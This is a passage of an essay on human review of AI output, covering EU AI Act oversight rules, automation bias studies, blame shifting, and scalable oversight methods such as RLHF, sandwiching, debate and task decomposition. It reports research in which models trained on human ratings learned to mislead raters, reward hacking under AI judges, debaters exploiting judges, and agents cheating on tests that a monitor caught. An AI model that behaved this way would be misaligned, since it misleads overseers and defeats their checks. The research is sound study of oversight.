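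Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In principle, this rules out both the administrator and the pharmacist with 36 seconds.

Neither article applies yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

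Washington State has a comparable rule for government use of facial recognition. Decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people need "meaningful human review" by someone trained who has the authority to change the decision. The rule is one of 41 policies that Ben Green surveyed in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

Both rules describe the reviewer's qualifications and powers, but neither sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but an organisation could still appoint a qualified person, train them, give them an override button, and never find out whether they notice mistakes.

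### Reasons to want a person there

On the answerability view, a signature from a pharmacist who can judge the answer gives a doctor someone to question and a harmed patient someone to hold to account, which the administrator's email did not.

Reviewers may also have information that the system lacks. A pharmacist might know that many patients on one ward take a third drug that nobody entered into the system. Green discusses a case from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. When the software produced wrong scores, the staff overrode many of them.

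Finally, a reviewer gives the organisation a chance to stop using a faulty system, which can be valuable even if the reviewer often misses errors. Suppose a faulty update makes the model repeat the same type of error, and the pharmacist has a 40% chance of noticing it each time. The chance of missing it five times in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the pharmacist will probably notice and can suspend the system. This assumes that missing the error once doesn't make the pharmacist more likely to miss it again. The calculation fails if the pharmacist has never heard of the problem and would miss it every time.

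### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how often a real product misleads them.

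Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the three altered cases accounted for the whole difference, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained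 physicians would have done worse.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, come closest to measuring how many errors a reviewer catches. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answer with its cited sources and let them change their answers. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

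That figure leaves out questions on which the physician and the AI were both wrong at first. The study's counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%. In some of the other 61, the physician may have rejected the AI's answer but chosen a different wrong one, so 34% may understate how often physicians noticed a problem.

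The sources made a large difference. When the AI was wrong and the physicians had been right, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. It was reasonable to pay attention to the sources, because the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where a majority of raters found at least one source supportive, and on 65.8% of the rest. But a wrong answer is more dangerous when it comes with an apparently relevant source, even when the reader is a doctor.

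Some studies have found much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the help of an AI model, which was wrong in only 120 of them. Its help corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, and the researchers found only 12 cases of harm from adopting the model's error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7% among pathologists. They were generally reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even correct ones. Time pressure did not make the bias significantly more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

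Pathologists may resist bad advice better because they have the tissue in front of them and their own diagnosis. That can't be the whole explanation, since the physicians in Chanda's study also gave their own answers first. A reviewer who receives only the AI's answer and has no independent opinion to compare it with lacks these advantages.

A more accurate system may make its reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. If 99 answers in 100 are right, a reviewer can go all day without finding an error, which makes it hard to keep checking carefully.

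### What readers infer from a signature

Suppose the hospital's AI system answers 1,000 questions about drugs and 5% of its answers, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer catches 40% of the wrong answers, a slightly higher share than Chanda's physicians corrected, and approves all the right ones. The reviewer stops 20 errors and approves the other 30, so 3.1% of the 980 approved answers are wrong.

Doctors who see the signature do not know what share of errors the reviewer catches. If they assume it is 95%, they will expect two or three errors among the approved answers, or about 0.3%. The true rate is roughly twelve times as high. If the answers had come with the administrator's note instead, doctors who knew the system's record would have correctly expected 5% of them to be wrong.

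The signed answers are still better than the unsigned ones, but doctors who see a signature may skip a check they would otherwise have made. Suppose a specialist pharmacist catches 80% of the errors in the answers doctors bring, and doctors consult the pharmacist unless they think a signature makes this unnecessary.

| What happens to the 1,000 answers | Wrong answers used | Share of used answers that are wrong |
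|---|---|---|
| No review, and doctors use them without asking | 50 | 5.0% |
| Reviewer signs, and doctors rely on the signature | 30 | 3.1% |
| No review, but an honest note leads doctors to ask the specialist | 10 | 1.0% |
| Reviewer signs and states the 40% catch rate, and doctors still ask | 6 | 0.6% |

On these assumptions, the signature leaves three times as many errors as the honest note. The note's advantage disappears if doctors ignore it, as readers in several experiments on labels seem to have done, or if there is no specialist to ask. The last row also assumes that the specialist is as good at finding the errors the reviewer missed as at finding others. The missed errors may be the hardest to find, so the real figure is probably higher.

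### When the reviewer makes things worse

The example assumes that the reviewer never rejects a right answer, but real reviewers do. In Chanda's study, the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, which is better than the 82.6% the physicians achieved with its help. They ended up right in 31 decisions where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 where it was right. (The questions came from public test sets that the AI may have seen during training, so it might do less well with real patients.)

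*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines two opposite effects, and the difference matters for any rule about reviewers. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. With the same design, but for fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate and people 55%, and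 together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers in a newer analysis that covers generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task, though the analysis cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

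*AutoAnalysis* is also an example of what it studies, because AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability. They also had a model from a different family audit the work, and they take full responsibility for the paper. Because they disclose these checks, readers can decide how much to rely on their taking responsibility.

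Even given these results, organisations may have reason to keep reviewers where AI is more accurate. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so they could replace a right answer with a wrong one. A pharmacist who could only delay an answer and ask for a second opinion would do less harm when wrong. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a hospital would accept many needless delays to avoid one fatal drug combination. But as AI improves, reviewers with the final say will lower accuracy on more subjects, and rules that require them will need some other justification.

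### False security and misplaced blame

Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight that policies require of them, and that the policies nevertheless create a false sense of security by making faulty systems look acceptable. An agency that might have rejected an unreliable algorithm can adopt it because a person will check the output. If something then goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

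Suppose tests show that the hospital's model labels one in ten harmful drug pairs as "safe". The hospital should then ask whether to use the model for this purpose at all. Requiring a pharmacist to sign each answer makes that question seem less urgent, although nobody has shown that pharmacists would catch those errors.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains what may happen to the pharmacist. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the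 cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the reading operators used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

Certification can build this transfer of blame into a system. Regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. If the pilot then fails, the software still counts as having worked, so only the pilot is left to blame. Elish applies this to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Its pilots had enough information to save the aircraft, but years of automated flight had left them poorly prepared to use it. A reviewer in a hospital could easily be in the same position, with formal power to override the model but little practice working without it.

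The nearest person does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered nothing. People blamed the manufacturer. Elish attributes this partly to the operators having no way to notice the fault, and partly to the investigations that took place before the public heard about the problem.

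Defenders of review rules can also reply that a well-written rule partly protects reviewers. Once Article 26 applies to the system, a hospital that appoints a reviewer without the competence, time or authority to do the job will itself be in breach. A pharmacist who expects to answer for every signature also has a good reason to refuse to sign a hundred an hour. This reply works only if reviewers can safely refuse and somebody enforces the employer's duty.

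Green proposes moving oversight from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved. This would deal with a bad system before anyone had to sign its output. But it would not catch a wrong answer about a particular patient, so a hospital could sensibly want both the prior justification and the pharmacist's check.

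### A consultancy's report and a company's code

In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that the consultancy Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a A$440,000 report. The report examined a computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare. It cited academic papers that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed the errors when he saw that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. A revised version disclosed the use of a generative AI system. The government department said the recommendations had not changed.

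Officials who received the report could reasonably assume that someone at Deloitte had opened its references. The officials could have done this themselves without any expertise in welfare law, but the firm's reputation made it seem unnecessary. As with the invented finding in Illingworth's article, the person who caught the mistake already knew the literature. Accountability did help, since the government could complain to the firm and recovered some money, but only after an outsider had done the checking expected of Deloitte.

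Software companies now depend heavily on review. According to Infobae in October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If a day's code took ten minutes to read then, it would now take more than seven and a half hours, so engineers can hardly be reading all of it as closely as they once did.

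These engineers are much better able than the administrator to evaluate Claude's output. They understand programming, can run the code to check it, and can often reverse a bad change within minutes. But running code reveals problems only in the situations somebody thought to test, and if Claude also wrote the tests, they may contain the same mistakes as the code. Anthropic's figures measure how much code Claude writes, not how many of its mistakes the engineers catch. Curl's maintainers keep confirming vulnerabilities in code they had already accepted, which suggests that even careful reviewers miss a good deal.

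An employer can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by secretly adding answers it knows are wrong, then removing them before anyone acts on them. If a hospital pharmacist caught 20 out of 50, the true rate would probably be between about 28% and 54%. The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones, because an absurd dose is much easier to spot than a missing warning about kidney disease. The hospital could then replace the word "approved" with a description of what the pharmacist checked and what share of errors reviewers usually catch. If that share were four in ten, doctors would know they still had reason to question the answers.

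## Methods for helping people judge work beyond their competence

A hospital can test its reviewers with planted errors only if somebody knows which answers are wrong. AI developers increasingly have nobody who knows, because they want models to do work that few people can check. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge unaided. These methods are important to *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because developers use people's judgments both to train and to check their models.

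### Training on human ratings

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Correctness affects training only through the raters' judgments. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of error, training can make that error more common.

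Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. They approve 70% of its answers overall. Training can raise that figure by making more answers right or by making wrong answers more convincing. If raters came to approve 65% of the wrong answers, overall approval would rise to 80% with no gain in accuracy. The likelihood ratio of an approval would fall from 2.25 to about 1.4, making it weaker evidence that an answer is right. Approving wrong answers they can't judge has a wider effect than the administrator forwarding one to a committee, because the raters' approvals help shape every later answer the model gives.

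Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They tried two training signals for the first model: ratings of similar answers, and the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website. They rewarded the second model for code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

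The researchers then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
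| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) notes that where approval rose by 9.4 points, correctness fell by 1.8. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they had not become lazier. The question-answering model got better at inventing statistics and picking out helpful quotations, and the other model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often, so the flawed signal seems to have caused the problem.

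The models are long out of date, and the raters were competent but rushed, more like the pharmacist with 36 seconds per answer than the administrator. But later work supports the general point. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data make a model more inclined to agree with its users. Replacing the human raters with an AI does not remove the problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising after the model's accuracy had begun to fall. The researchers could see this because they had kept an answer key out of the training, and a developer without one would not know when to stop.

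Raters can learn from experience which models to trust only if they find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of science, logic and probability questions with an AI adviser. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, advisers with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, and advisers that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the good and bad advisers were equally persuasive.

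### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching* in 2021 as a way to test oversight methods before anyone has to depend on them. The model is sandwiched between non-experts, who use it with some method of oversight to do work they could not do or judge alone, and experts, who give no help and then mark the results. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision. To run such a test, the hospital could have the administrator settle fifty drug questions with a model's help and ask a pharmacist to mark the answers.

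In the first well-known test, Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. On their reading, some of the gain may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. That approach helps only while people know things the model doesn't, and it would not help the administrator.

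Recchia and colleagues then ran their own test with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning an older OpenAI model. The model's answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all of them. When the model's answer was wrong, participants still reached the right one in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%, close to the share of errors that Chanda's physicians corrected. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked it beforehand but supported the right one when participants questioned it. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by combining several replies.

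Some participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

Sandwiching tests a method but offers no protection by itself. Because it needs experts to mark the results, it cannot show directly that the method will also work where there are no experts, as developers hope.

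### Debate

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. The models are rewarded for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that defending a lie is harder than refuting one. If one model told a committee that two drugs were safe together, its opponent would look for an enzyme or a group of patients that showed otherwise. The committee would then have to settle one disputed point rather than all the pharmacology behind the answer.

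Experiments on debate before 2025 had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help human judges. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. But Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer without one.

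*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large experiment with human judges, which involved 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. In the basic version, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Others questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

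Combining several judges' votes helped more. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, groups went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing.

These are real gains, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the weaker models tested as judges, got 85% of the same questions right before it saw any debate. An organisation that trusted its models would therefore do better to ask one directly. Debate is meant for cases where people can't assume a model is giving its honest best answer. Developers also can't safely hand the judging to a weaker model. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

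Debate may be more useful during training. In their mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues added a critic rewarded for convincing the weaker judge that a solution was wrong. The judge's verdicts and the solutions both stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. They had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit its critiques grew longer and won almost every time, as the judge favoured length. The researchers think training debaters will probably teach them to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

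### Whether the judge has evaluated the claim

Suppose the administrator judges a debate about the two drugs and decides that the model arguing for "safe" won. It is unclear whether the administrator has now evaluated the claim or is still relaying it.

On the answerability view, this depends on what settled the debate. If the losing model relied on a study and the winner showed that the study concerned a different drug, the administrator can open the study, confirm which drug it tested and defend that point to a doctor. If the winner seemed to know more, the administrator can answer only for saying that it won. Even in the first case, the administrator has judged only one objection and can't say whether a pharmacist would have raised another that neither model mentioned.

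Defenders of the instrument view would treat the models, the rules and the judge as one instrument and ask how often its verdicts are right. If the judge is right 57.6% of the time whichever side is correct, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A committee that was 90% sure could then become 92% sure, assuming the debate's errors are independent of the model's original error. But unlike a thermometer, a model trained on judges' verdicts adapts to its judges, so a success rate measured before such training may not hold afterwards, as Wen and colleagues found with their raters.

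In training, a verdict usually becomes a number, and any note attached to it disappears. This is a problem for the labelling view, on which the administrator has done enough by writing "the model arguing for 'safe' won, and I know no pharmacology". A confidence score is one kind of label that a training process can use. Carro and colleagues found that judges were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 75.0% of the time in the 28% of judgments where they were at least 85% confident. The judges' doubts therefore carried some information about which verdicts were wrong, unlike "I can't assess this", which the administrator would attach to right and wrong answers alike.

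Optimists about debate reply that a judge can evaluate a claim without understanding its subject, because the opponent has the hard job of finding the flaw and the judge only has to recognise it. They can also point to recent progress, since debate improved human judgments in Carro's experiment and slowed the decline in Kenton's.

Sceptics doubt that judges are responding to flaws. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only how one side argued its case moved 369 people's verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points. Judges often have little besides the arguments on which to base a verdict. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), for example, people judged debates about COVID-19 without access to the articles the debaters cited. Sceptics also expect the problem to grow.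 *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

The sceptics have the better case for now, at least where judges see only the arguments. A judge who would have chosen the other side had it written in a different style has not evaluated the claim, even if the verdict is correct. But the judges in Carro's experiment were somewhat more likely to side with a true statement than a false one, so their agreement adds a little evidence, unlike the administrator's forwarding.

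### Critiques and smaller questions

A simpler method is to have a model write a critique of an answer, so the reader knows where to look. The reader still has to decide whether the critique is right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model for finding mistakes, outperformed individual people in 2024, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

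AI critiques have since become common in scientific reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference, where survey respondents said that the AI reviews caught technical errors human reviewers had missed but sometimes misread the papers. A critique can therefore be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals. On three separate points in one review, one scientist was in much the same position as the administrator, admitting each time to not being an expert in the analysis procedure but writing that the critique "seems reasonable".

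*Task decomposition* means splitting work into parts small enough for a person to check. Jain and colleagues built a model that breaks a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, quotes what it finds, and gives a verdict with its reasoning. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers. The model judged 87.7% of them correctly, while people working alone got 75.1% right. But people did better on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, so the researchers gave those to people and accepted the model's verdicts on the rest.

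They then varied how much of the model's work people could see. On the 280 difficult sentences, people who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the model's hidden verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Adding a short debate in which the model argued both sides neither helped nor harmed. When several people voted on each difficult sentence after seeing only the evidence, the combined system judged 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences correctly, better than people or the model alone.

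This is one of the more promising results because it gives people a task they can do, deciding whether a quotation supports a claim. The benefit may not last. In a later test with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, people did better alone and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Decomposition also has limits that better displays won't remove. Someone who judges each of 20 independent steps correctly 98% of the time will judge all 20 correctly only 67% of the time. A checker can also judge every part correctly and still miss a problem with the whole. Two drugs might each be safe at standard doses, and neither might affect how the body breaks down the other, yet combining them could be dangerous because both lower blood pressure. To notice that the question about combined effects is missing,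 the checker has to know what a complete list of questions would contain.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke tasks into parts and reviewed the AI's output critically, while novices more often copied it after a superficial look. Working in ways that preserved understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished, so an employer who rewards only finished work may discourage working that way.

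### Judging safety research itself

Developers also want AI systems to do alignment research, which raises the question of who can judge its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety projects. Claude wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then rescored the proposals.

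The experts found this hard too. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments they were strongly confident in afterward. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label on 77% of them. The estimate is rough because it often combines one person's score for the first proposal with someone else's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

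The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of the 92. Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best of many random guessers would do so more often. Other leading models scored near chance. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both sides, since the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable had no web search. The labels also show only what experts preferred, since nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing.

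Models do far better when a test can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and inventing facts. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them, and saw their scores on three to five public tests. The best methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen and worked on larger models.

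Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could learn from failed attempts. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The agents' success depended on safeguards people had designed. Optimising for a single test produced methods that did not work on others, much as training on raters' approval produced answers that were more convincing but no better. An AI monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, and others secretly used data from the tests. The researchers excluded these runs, but any cheating the monitor missed would still be in the results.

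The two studies used different tasks, so they don't prove that measurability explains the difference, but that is the most likely explanation. It suggests that once a fault has several good tests, a person adds little by approving each attempted fix. Someone competent still has to decide which faults matter, whether a test for deception measures deception, and which projects to pursue when no test exists. Chen and colleagues likewise leave the choice of tests to people. If those people cannot judge whether a test captures the fault, then "the model passed" is another claim they are passing on but cannot check.
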